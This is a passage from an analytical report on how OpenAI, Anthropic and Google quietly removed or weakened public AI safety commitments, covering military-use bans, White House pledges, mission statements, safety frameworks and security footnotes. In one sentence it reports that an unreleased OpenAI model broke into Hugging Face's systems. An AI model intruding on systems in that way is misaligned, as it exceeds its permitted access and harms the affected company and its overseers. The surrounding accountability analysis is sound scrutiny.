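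The case for benign uses justifies narrowing the ban, but not removing it without telling anyone. OpenAI could have written, "You may not use our models for weapons or combat. Other military uses are allowed." That is as short as what it published and much clearer. Before the edit, a defence contractor who read the policy would at least have known that military use was banned. Afterwards, even the company's spokesperson would not say which military uses the harm rule covered.

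In January 2024 the practical effect of the change was still unclear, and The Intercept acknowledged that nothing OpenAI then sold could plausibly kill anyone directly. OpenAI's defence work has since grown well beyond cybersecurity. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve systems that defend against drones. In June 2025 the Defense Department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes for both warfighting and administration, and in February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks.

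With these deals, OpenAI entered a market that the deleted words had covered. A customer who had accepted "clearer" and "more readable" as the explanation for the edit would have been badly prepared for that. The deals don't establish what OpenAI intended when it edited the page, because its plans could have changed in the two years between.

On the four questions, OpenAI said that the document had changed, but it did not name the ban it dropped or describe the change as a retreat. The reason it gave readers explained why it rewrote the page, not why it now allowed military work. This was a silent edit with a partial acknowledgement. OpenAI explained the deletion at most six days later, in an email to a reporter who already had the old text.

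### Anthropic's list of White House commitments

In early March 2025, The Midas Project, the campaigning non-profit that runs the Watchtower dashboard, wrote on X that Anthropic had removed several commitments from its website. These were among the commitments that Anthropic and six other companies had accepted at the White House in July 2023. Anthropic had listed them on its "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" page, which it had since renamed the Transparency Hub.

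According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the text Anthropic deleted included promises to share information across the industry about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic left its commitments on AI-generated sexual images in place.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied under the posts. "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion," he wrote, adding that Anthropic was working on a fix and that "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments". People of Color in Tech took this to mean that Anthropic had not removed the commitments on purpose, but Clark did not say that in the quoted remarks. He denied that the company's conduct had changed, which could be true whether the removal was an accident or an employee deliberately cut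 the text because it seemed redundant.

#### Two explanations for the deletion

The change of name suggests that Anthropic redesigned the page. A page called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments" would naturally list the promises one by one. On the current page, Anthropic explains that the voluntary frameworks overlap considerably, so it has organised the overview by subject and named the related frameworks in each part. Converting a page from one arrangement to the other requires cutting a lot of repeated text, and a promise can be lost by accident.

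The other explanation is political, since a company worried about Donald Trump's new administration might well want to drop a Biden-era pledge on discrimination. Trump had returned to office in January 2025, revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI and signed his own, which called for AI "free from ideological bias". People of Color in Tech described the deletion alongside these orders and noted that several technology companies had removed diversity language from their websites.

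This would explain why Anthropic removed the pledge on bias research, but not why it removed the promise to share information about risks, which wasn't political in that way. Nor does it explain why Anthropic kept the commitments on sexual images, which also came from Biden's White House. The redesign explains all the known facts a little better, though nobody outside Anthropic has evidence that settles the question.

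#### Does deleting a pledge withdraw it?

Anthropic made its promises to the US government and the public in July 2023, and the text remains available elsewhere. OpenAI reprinted it, and civil society groups listed the commitments at the time, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). By removing the copy on its own website, Anthropic did not change its promises or tell the government and the public that those promises were over. The commitments had not lapsed either, since the companies meant them to last until similar regulations came into force, and Congress had passed none by March 2025.

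Anthropic had also repeated most of the promises when it signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so the deletion did not withdraw the pledge, as Clark's reply confirmed.

But a copy on another website doesn't serve the same purpose as the list, which Anthropic had published so that readers could compare what the company did with what it had promised. Without the promises, readers have only a description of what the company does.

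On the page as updated on 23 July 2026, Anthropic describes its work on the two deleted subjects in the present tense. It writes that it "conducts research on discriminatory model outputs", and in the section on sharing information about risks it cites its role as a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and its work with the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Both passages are good evidence that Clark was right about the company's conduct. But if Anthropic ended its research on discrimination next year, it could delete the sentence without breaking anything written on that page, whereas a company that had pledged to do such research would have to explain why it stopped.

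None of the labels that Anthropic attaches to the parts of the page refers to the commitments of July 2023. The labels refer to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the two pledges from the Seoul summit, a pledge from the summit in New Delhi, and agreements on elections, child safety and terrorist content. The only label that refers to a White House commitment concerns sexual images. The 2023 commitments could still appear in the separate list of voluntary commitments at the end of the page, but a reader can't tell from the sections which practices are supposed to fulfil them.

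Clark's "fix" is hard to verify for a similar reason. Anthropic offers archived versions of the page, but it files them by half-year, starting with January to June 2025. The complaint falls in that first half-year, and the deletion and any repair may well too. An archive with one version per half-year could easily miss the version that led to the complaint. An investigator would need third-party snapshots from February and March 2025.

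None of the accounts of the deletion mentions any notice from Anthropic, so the answer to all four questions at the time is no. Anthropic's edit was therefore more silent than OpenAI's, but it probably mattered less, because OpenAI went on to say that it wanted to do things the old text had prevented, while Anthropic insisted that it was still doing everything the old text required. Clark referred to the commitments in a dated public statement, which critics can quote back to the company. But he did not repeat what they were, so a reader who saw only his reply would not know what Anthropic had promised to do about bias.

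### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

OpenAI's non-profit parent describes its mission in its annual tax return, and in the return for 2024 it cut the description from several sentences to one. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, presented this as the removal of the word "safely" and wrote that every earlier filing had contained it. But the same article reproduces the wording from each filing, and "safely" occurs only in those for 2022 and 2023.

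The versions Willison copied from the filings show the same thing. Earlier filings did mention safety, but they used the word "safe" to describe the technology.

| Tax year | On safety | On profit | On openness | On who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Help the world build safe AI | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "openly share our plans and capabilities" | Humanity as a whole |
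| 2018–2019 | Same | Same | Nothing | Same |
| 2020 | Same | Same | Nothing | Humanity |
| 2021 | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI | Same | Nothing | Humanity |
| 2022–2023 | Same, and AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Same | Nothing | Humanity |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | "all of humanity" |

The article's headline also counts wrongly. Six different wordings make five changes, because the first wording didn't change anything.

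Some of the changes are trivial, such as the loss of "as a whole" in 2020. Others are hard to judge as stronger or weaker. In 2021 OpenAI replaced its aim of helping the world build safe AI with a statement that it would develop and deploy safe AI itself. This dropped the offer to help others, but it also made OpenAI responsible for the safety of its own products, which is closer to a pledge than a wish for the whole world is. Adding "safely" a year later strengthened the statement again. The removal of that word made headlines, but it had been in the filings for two of the nine years.

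An accurate headline would have been that OpenAI mentioned safe AI in its mission for eight years and then stopped. That deletion is fair to criticize, but it is less dramatic than removing a founding word.

#### The rest of the form, and the Charter

OpenAI removed safety from the mission box in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* but left it in the same return's account of the year's work. That account says the company set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, "recognizing the importance of building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity", which is almost word for word the mission of the previous two years. The account ends with a reference to "safe, effective, and productive" AI.

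The mission in the 2024 filing was new to OpenAI's tax returns, but OpenAI had already published it in April 2018. It appeared at the start of the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of the principles the company would follow, which gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The filing uses the same sentence without the definition. For about six years, then, OpenAI had one mission on its website and a longer, differently worded one in its tax returns.

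Gioino quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it "rephrased" its mission in this way and meant to pursue it mainly "by attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits with the world. She treats the statement as a comment on the company's recent restructuring. But OpenAI had used the phrase about building safe AGI in March 2019, when it announced its first profit-making arm, so the statement probably describes the company's history rather than the tax return signed in November 2025. If so, it doesn't explain the filing, but it does support the view that the filing was updated to match an older text.

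The comparison with the Charter only partly clears OpenAI, because OpenAI copied the Charter's mission into the form but left out its statements about safety. In the Charter, the sentence after the mission says that OpenAI will attempt to build "safe and beneficial" AGI, and a later section is about long-term safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the change, argues that it will be hard to hold the boards of the non-profit and the company it controls accountable for safety when neither mission explicitly mentions it.

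This matters somewhat because OpenAI states in the filing that its related organisations are legally bound to pursue the non-profit's mission. A director who wanted to delay a dangerous product could once have cited the words "safe AI technology", but would now have to argue that the product doesn't benefit humanity. Most people would accept that argument, but a colleague eager to release the product could answer that its benefits outweigh the danger.

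However, the form requires only a brief description of the mission. An organisation's legal purpose is set out in its certificate of incorporation, and a change there would matter far more than a shorter summary for the tax authorities. Ebrahim goes beyond the accountability argument when he says that the changes "explicitly signal" that OpenAI ranks profit above safety. That claim is too strong, because leaving out a word is not an explicit statement, and the missing word appears on the next page.

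#### The phrase that got less attention

The edit that removed "safely" also removed a phrase that had been in the filings much longer. In all eight filings from 2016 to 2023, OpenAI described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Neither the new sentence nor the Charter's mission sentence has an equivalent. The headline about "safely" drew attention away from this deletion, though Willison noticed it and joked that OpenAI could finally start to focus on its financial returns.

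In this case the wording changed along with the company's structure. Gioino reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company restructured. After the restructuring, the non-profit held 26% of the business, Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. A company with these owners needs to generate a financial return, so the old phrase would have been untrue.

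The filing's date also fits this reading. The filing covers 2024, but Sam Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, and it uses the organisation's new name, OpenAI Foundation. The "2024" label is therefore not evidence that OpenAI dropped the phrase before it restructured.

OpenAI had removed the openness clause much earlier, in its filing for 2018. Until then it had written that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Of everything OpenAI cut over the nine filings, this clause comes closest to something an outsider could check, since outsiders can see whether a lab publishes its plans. But OpenAI had written only that it wanted to share them, without committing to do so.

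#### Is this a silent edit?

The form has a box for the mission but none for changes to it, so OpenAI did not tell readers that it had revised the text, what it had removed or why. OpenAI never described the revision as a retreat, and in the statement that Gioino quotes, it denied that it was one, saying that "The words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Judged strictly by the four questions, the revision was as silent as Anthropic's deletion.

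It is much less certain that the change weakened a pledge. A mission describes an organisation's purpose, and only parts of this one described what OpenAI would do. The closest to a pledge was the goal to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology". OpenAI removed it from a document with some legal standing and kept a similar statement in the Charter, which has less. That is a small loss of accountability, and it is fair to call that part of the edit silent. The larger claim, that OpenAI had given up safety as part of its mission in 2025, depends on comparing one tax return with the previous one and ignoring the Charter and the rest of the form.

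### Edits to usage policies in 2026

Trackers reported several changes to Anthropic's usage policy in 2026. On inspection, none of them is a confirmed silent edit.

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded a change on 6 March. Anthropic had supposedly removed the subtitle "Anthropic Usage Policy" from under the heading "Usage Policy", and the rules stayed the same. ConductAtlas rated the change as low in severity and called it cosmetic. Anthropic may not have edited the page at all, because the subtitle could have disappeared when the tracker changed how it extracted text. ConductAtlas captured the two versions three minutes apart, and a few days later it logged the removal of a similar repeated label from Anthropic's privacy policy. A reader who saw only an entry for "Anthropic Usage Policy" with a date and two different hashes could not tell this change from the withdrawal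 of a promise.

ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026) lists a modification to Anthropic's policy on 27 February, with a high negative impact on users. But the summary under that heading describes the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security because the company refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anyone counting the tracker's entries to see which companies weaken their policies would count this one against Anthropic, even though it describes the company's refusal to do so.

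Anthropic announced the policy that took effect on 12 November 2026, which changed many rules. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026) dates the announcement to 8 October, which gave customers 35 days' notice. Most coverage focused on a new ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. Infobae's *Anthropic prohíbe el maltrato a Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the revision to its models' growing abilities, new patterns of misuse and a need for clearer examples, and that it said several of the changes wrote down rules it was already applying.

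At least one change loosened a rule. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic removed its blanket ban on personalised voter and campaign targeting. The policy's text is consistent with this. In the section on democratic processes, Anthropic forbids false information about elections, impersonation of candidates, automated calls that conceal their artificial origin, and the use of deception or intimidation to keep people from voting, but the section has no general rule against targeting.

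A campaign might want Claude to use its own list of supporters to write one truthful letter to tenants about rents and another to pensioners about hospitals. According to Business Today, the old policy clearly prohibited this, and nothing in the new section does. By the test used for the military ban, this change weakened the policy, even though Anthropic tightened other rules in the same revision.

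Anthropic told its customers that the policy was changing and when, so this was not a silent edit. It is less clear whether the company also named the rule it dropped. The passages from the announcement in Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* describe rules that Anthropic consolidated, clarified or added, but none that it removed. But Business Today gives an example of what the change now allows, preparing voter information in different languages, and reporters usually get that sort of detail from a company's own explanation. If Anthropic gave that explanation in its announcement, the change comes close to an announced reversal on a minor point. If not, Anthropic only partially acknowledged the change.

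ConductAtlas captured the new policy and summarised the changes, but it would not have helped anyone looking for this deletion because its summary does not mention voters. The summary mentions the new structure, the weapons rules, a verification programme for security researchers and the addition of "warn" to the list of penalties.

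## Announcements and changelogs that omit or play down a retreat

Google announced new AI principles in February 2025 without mentioning the promises it had dropped. Two months later, OpenAI left two retreats out of the changelog for its revised safety framework. In May 2025, Anthropic logged a looser security rule and published a marked-up copy of the policy, but called the change minor.

### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

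Google published its first AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles included a four-item list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". On 4 February 2025 Google replaced them with a shorter text that has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and no list of exclusions.

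| What Google would not pursue in 2018 | Nearest text in the 2025 principles | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks | Google deploys applications whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" | Little, since the old entry already weighed benefits against risks |
| Weapons and other technologies meant mainly to injure people | None | The exclusion has gone |
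| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Google uses oversight and due diligence to align its work with international law and human rights | The new text does not mention surveillance |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | The same clause on oversight | Google now promises a process where it used to promise a refusal |

In 2018 Google weighed benefits against risks only for the first kind of technology and refused the other three outright, but now it weighs them for everything. If an arms manufacturer had asked Google to build guidance software for a missile, Google would have had to refuse under the old list. Under the new principles it can consider the request and argue that an accurate missile in the hands of a democratic government does more good than harm. This is a weakening change by the test from the first section, because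 the old text plainly forbade something that the new text does not.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, presented the new principles in a blog post that also introduced Google's annual report on responsible AI. They wrote that AI had developed quickly since 2018 and that billions of people now used it. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, guided by values such as freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments that share those values should together build AI that protects people and "supports national security".

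AFP reported that Google did not mention the old promises in the post. A reader who had never seen the 2018 list would not have learned from the post that Google had once ruled out weapons. Google did add a note at the top of its 2018 post saying that it had updated the principles and where to find the current ones. It did not say in the note what had changed, but it left the old post online with the full list, so anyone who suspected a deletion could confirm it on Google's website without an archive.

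#### Does the argument about democracies justify the change?

Hassabis and Manyika had a serious point. Armed forces that threaten democracies are adopting AI, and if the most capable companies in democratic countries refuse to help with defence, their governments will have to rely on weaker suppliers. Someone who accepts this could reasonably think Google's 2018 rule had become irresponsible.

The argument about democracies justifies supporting national security, but Google's old principles already allowed that. When Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, announced them in 2018, he wrote that Google would go on working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. To justify deleting the entry on weapons, Hassabis and Manyika would have had to argue that Google should help build weapons, and they did not. The argument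 fits the other deleted entries even less well, because a company that wants AI to reflect respect for human rights has no obvious reason to drop a promise not to build technology whose purpose violates them.

Critics focused on weapons. Human Rights Watch told the BBC that AI can "complicate accountability" for life-or-death battlefield decisions. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, told Bloomberg that Google would probably now work on technology that can kill people directly. Her prediction goes further than the text, which permits such work but contains no plan to do it. The disagreement is about whether a company should bind itself in advance. If Google's managers can be trusted to judge each contract well, a flat exclusion only stops them from accepting good ones. But the exclusion was useful if commercial pressure is likely to distort their judgement, because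 it left them no decision to make.

A year later Google described the change in even fewer words. In the foreword to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Laurie Richardson, the vice-president for trust and safety, wrote that the company had updated the principles "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI, but she did not mention the list. The list mattered in practice because, according to the report, the principles guide the expert reviews of Google's AI launches. A reviewer who could have rejected a weapons product in 2024 by pointing to one line has to make a case against it in 2026.

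Google said that the document had changed, but it did not name the exclusions it had dropped or admit a retreat. It gave reasons for the new principles but not for removing the old list. Like OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military uses, this was a silent edit with a partial acknowledgement.

### OpenAI's list of twelve changes

OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a beta in December 2023. It published the second on 15 April 2025, and this was the first revision, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The new document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a changelog at the back with twelve numbered entries, introduced by the words "Key changes include". This is far more than Google offered, and readers can use it to check OpenAI's account of its revision entry by entry.

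#### Tests of fine-tuned models

Under the framework, OpenAI tests whether a new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example. The result depends on how hard the testers try. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may look harmless even though it is capable of answering them. Testers can get around this by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a small set of chosen examples. A copy fine-tuned on laboratory procedures shows more of what a determined attacker might get out of the model.

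OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* committed the company to testing "fine-tuned versions" of its models, adapted to the kind of misuse in question and stripped of safeguards. Version 2 makes a narrower promise to test each model at its highest settings, with the best supporting software, in a form that rarely refuses a request on safety grounds. Testers should then match their effort to the access that attackers are likely to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Anyone who has the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can fine-tune it at will. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models secret, so version 2 largely drops the promise of fine-tuned tests for those models.

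Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed this and wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that he was criticizing OpenAI for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. That is slightly too broad, because the requirement still applies to models whose weights OpenAI releases. Starting to let customers fine-tune a model can also count as a change big enough to require a new assessment.

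The narrower rule is defensible because somebody who can only type questions into ChatGPT cannot fine-tune it, so a test on a fine-tuned copy may exaggerate what that person could achieve. The argument against it is that thieves might steal the weights, and a test should show how dangerous the model would be if they did. Adler accepted that people can disagree about whether tests on fine-tuned copies are necessary. He also thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it, but he complained that the company should have been clearer about having backed away from it.

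None of the twelve entries mentions the change. The closest is the sixth, in which OpenAI says it will "provide more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities and will "consider a range of techniques". OpenAI had replaced a definite promise to use one technique with a promise to consider several, but someone who read only that entry would conclude that the company had become more thorough. OpenAI's announcement of the same day, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not mention fine-tuning. Goldman and Kahn's article contains no reply from OpenAI to Adler. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, explained the revision as a whole to Axios, saying that "the purpose of the framework is to focus on catastrophic risks". That cannot explain this change, since fine-tuned tests are a way to find out whether a model poses such risks.

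#### Outside audits

The changelog omits a second weakening change. In the beta version, OpenAI said qualified, independent third parties "will" audit its test results and the matching safeguards, either by repeating the tests or by reviewing the methods. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The group of managers that oversees the framework "may opt" to ask independent experts for an opinion. The changelog's twelfth entry, on governance, describes that group's role but does not mention audits.

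The old policy promised that outsiders would check the results, although OpenAI's own staff decided how often these audits would take place, and the company could have gone years without one while keeping its promise. Under the new policy, OpenAI could make a series of releases with no outside check at all.

#### The word "medium"

In the second entry, OpenAI gives a questionable reason for a change that it does disclose. It used to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and it says it is dropping "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. But Goldman and Kahn point out that under the 2023 version, OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk. The medium level therefore helped determine which models OpenAI could release, which is hard to reconcile with its explanation.

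The substance changed less than this suggests. The old limit applied to the risk that remained once safeguards were in place, so in 2023 OpenAI could already have released a very capable model if its safeguards brought the rating down. Under version 2 it can release such a model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI says in the ninth entry that a judgement about safeguards has replaced the rating, and it calls its former method of repeating the same tests on the protected model "flawed". A careful reader can connect the two entries only if she already knows the old release rule, which the changelog does not repeat.

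#### The retreats that OpenAI stated

OpenAI was open about several other changes. For example, it said in the changelog, a separate explanatory box and the announcement that the framework no longer covers persuasion, such as the use of AI to swing an election. It explained that the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the risks of persuasion do not meet its criteria. It said it would handle those risks through its usage rules, its guidelines for model behavior and its investigations of misuse.

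OpenAI stated the change and its reason, so people were able to debate it on the merits within days. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. A researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended it, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found only one of OpenAI's criteria that could exclude persuasion, the rule that a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. He objected that a preparedness framework should track risks long before they become that serious. Google, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own safety framework later in 2025. Readers could not have had this kind of debate about outside audits from the changelog alone.

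OpenAI also wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills", in which staff rehearse their response to an emergency, because it preferred to test its safeguards continuously. Of the twelve entries, only this one opens with a verb that suggests the company will do less of something, while four open with "Clarify". The drills do not appear in the announcement, so only people who reached the appendix would have learned of the change.

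The most disputed change allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI described this vaguely in the changelog, promising to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", meaning the risk a model adds to what is already available elsewhere. In the announcement, it wrote much more plainly that it "may adjust" its requirements. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up".

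OpenAI attached conditions to this exception that answer part of his objection. It must first confirm that the rival has released such a system and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. OpenAI did not make the same commitment to publicly acknowledge changes to the framework itself.

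OpenAI said that the framework had changed, so the first of the four questions has the same answer for every part of the revision, but the answers to the other three vary from part to part.

| Weakening change | Named what it dropped | Admitted a retreat | Gave a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tests of fine-tuned models | No | No | No |
| Outside audits become optional | No | No | No |
| Persuasion leaves the framework | Yes | No | Yes |
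| Fewer safety drills | Yes, in the changelog only | Nearly, with "deprioritize" | Yes |
| Lower requirements if a rival has weak safeguards | Yes, most clearly in the announcement | No | Yes |

The first two entries are silent edits within a revision that OpenAI publicised widely. The other three are partial acknowledgements, and the one on drills comes close to an announced reversal. A single label for the whole revision would be too harsh on OpenAI over persuasion and too lenient over audits.

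#### The rewrite promised in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A few weeks earlier, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

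In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model". On 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, but it still measured the model against the framework of April 2025. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise, but it had to apply its highest risk level using a document it had planned to revise first.

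OpenAI seems not to have published a rewritten framework by mid-November 2026. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it contains, tests and monitors its models from training to release, but neither the title nor the summary presents the document as the new version. The current framework says OpenAI must halt development of a model at the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When the rewrite comes, readers can check whether it keeps that rule and whether its changelog mentions the rule.

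### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic must apply higher levels to models with more dangerous abilities. ASL-3 includes a security standard meant to stop attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model anywhere and remove its safeguards.

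On 14 May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2 of the policy, with one change to a footnote. In its list of versions, Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision". The footnote lists the attackers that the standard does not have to stop. The only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning people inside the company who work for a foreign government. Version 2.2 also excluded sophisticated insiders with no such connection. The entry for that version gives both the old and the new exclusion, and Anthropic linked a redline, a copy of the policy with every deletion and addition marked.

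Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as one who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer who can ask for two hours on a machine that runs Claude therefore counts as sophisticated, even if her computer skills are ordinary. The standard had to protect the weights against her before the change, but not after it. It still has to protect them against an office manager with no such access. Anthropic left the words "internal employees" in the main list of attackers that the standard covers, so a reader who skipped the footnote would think it covered all employees.

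Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and put the ASL-3 standard into effect for the first time.

#### Greenblatt's criticism

The next day, Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its requirements. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. He wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements" was not how a safety policy should work.

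He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not said how many employees could access the systems in question. He thought they could be a large share of the staff if the definition covered everyone who works with weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. The exclusion might also weaken protection against outsiders, because criminal gangs often break into a company by taking over an employee's account and may then be able to steal whatever that employee could.

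Anthropic had justified the change by arguing that theft contributes little to the danger that amateurs will make biological weapons with a model's help, and that the danger from models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher does not depend on theft. Greenblatt had some sympathy with the first point but replied that a stolen model might spread widely for other reasons and then reach the amateurs. He disputed the second, arguing that a model able to replace junior researchers would greatly speed up the work of any less careful group that stole it. The standard also has to be good enough until a model reaches the next level, by which time the weights would be worth far more to a thief.

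Greenblatt's most serious worry was that Anthropic might already have broken the policy, which requires ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic can no longer rule out that a model needs it. If Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met the standard in the new footnote but not the old one, it was in breach until it changed the footnote. Greenblatt said he could not show this. Anthropic might have met the old standard with expensive temporary measures, or it might have decided about the model only after the update. A large part of his complaint was that outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had complied.

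He also gave Anthropic credit for keeping a public log and explaining its changes in it, and thought most other AI companies had worse policies. His criticism drew heavily on that log, which let him quote the old and new exclusions and answer Anthropic's reasons one by one.

#### Late learning

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a company that honestly learns something late can look the same from outside. Engineers may discover that a requirement that seemed sensible is unreasonable only when they try to meet it, and they try hardest just before the deadline. Anthropic explains in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had begun to prepare before any model needed the standard. In those weeks of preparation, its security staff could well have discovered that protecting the weights from colleagues who handle them every day would slow research badly and add little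 safety.

The date of the edit therefore fits both accounts. Anthropic could have made them easier to tell apart by adding a sentence to the log saying whether its security had met the old standard on 13 May, which was Greenblatt's main question. A company that had learned late but in good faith could easily have written that sentence, unless its security had not met the standard.

The footnote came up again in a later online dispute over whether Anthropic's security has to withstand attacks by employees of the companies that run its data centres. One side argued that the revision of 14 May, though minor, had put such attacks outside the policy. The other replied that "insiders" normally means people who work at Anthropic, so the footnote could not apply to other companies' staff.

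Anthropic partly acknowledged the change rather than making it silently. It named what it had dropped and gave its reasons, but it did not admit a retreat, and calling the revision minor discouraged people from looking closer. Greenblatt was right to call the change quiet in that Anthropic had not publicised it beyond its changelog, but anyone who read the changelog could learn exactly which attackers Anthropic had excluded.

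### The promise to define the next safety level

The release of Claude Opus 4 also drew attention to a promise Anthropic made in September 2023. In the first version of its policy, the company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 and committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the rules for the next level would be settled before anyone had a model waiting for release and a reason to want lenient ones. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time in May 2025, but the policy then in force did not define ASL-4 in the way the company had promised.

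When a journalist asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 version, in which Anthropic had redefined the levels. An ASL was now a set of safeguards that could become stricter over time, and the company no longer had to define each level before reaching the one below. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define ASL-4's capability thresholds, the abilities that would require stricter safeguards.

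The second answer is partly right. In March 2025 Anthropic had added two thresholds that would require more than ASL-3: one for models that could help moderately resourced governments develop weapons of mass destruction, and one for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. But in 2023 it had also promised that, before it trained an ASL-3 model, it would specify the tests for detecting when a model was getting close to a threshold. Those tests were missing, so Anthropic had kept part of the promise and withdrawn the rest.

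#### Where a reader could find the change

Anthropic's web page summarising its revisions does not mention the promise. In the long entry for October 2024, Anthropic admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also discloses a change that weakens the policy, lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six, and explains that this was to avoid rushed work. Given this candour, a reader would not expect the same entry to leave out a dropped promise about the next safety level.

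Anthropic did discuss the change in a public redline document linked from the same page. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the October 2024 policy, in which Anthropic had already promised to record differences in a changelog. Anthropic seems to have kept that promise if the changelog inside the redline document counts, though few people would have seen it if most read only the web page.

The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could rewrite its commitments whenever it liked. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose each change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself to its mission. That procedure makes careless changes less likely, but the company can still leave an approved change out of what it tells the public on the web page.

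In its web summary, Anthropic said that the policy had changed but did not name this promise, admit a retreat from it or give a reason. It did name the change in the redline, so the edit was partly acknowledged to readers who opened that document but silent for everyone else. Anthropic was much more open in February 2026, when it fully reversed a more important promise in version 3.0.

Readers still have to open the redline to understand Anthropic's later log entries. In the entry for version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, the company says it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers cannot tell from this whether a model now has to be more or less dangerous before the stricter rules apply.

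### What readers infer from an incomplete list

When a company rewrites a policy without publishing a changelog, readers know they haven't been told what changed, so anyone who depends on a particular promise has to look for it in the new text. A changelog makes them less likely to check, because they reasonably assume that anything it leaves out has stayed the same.

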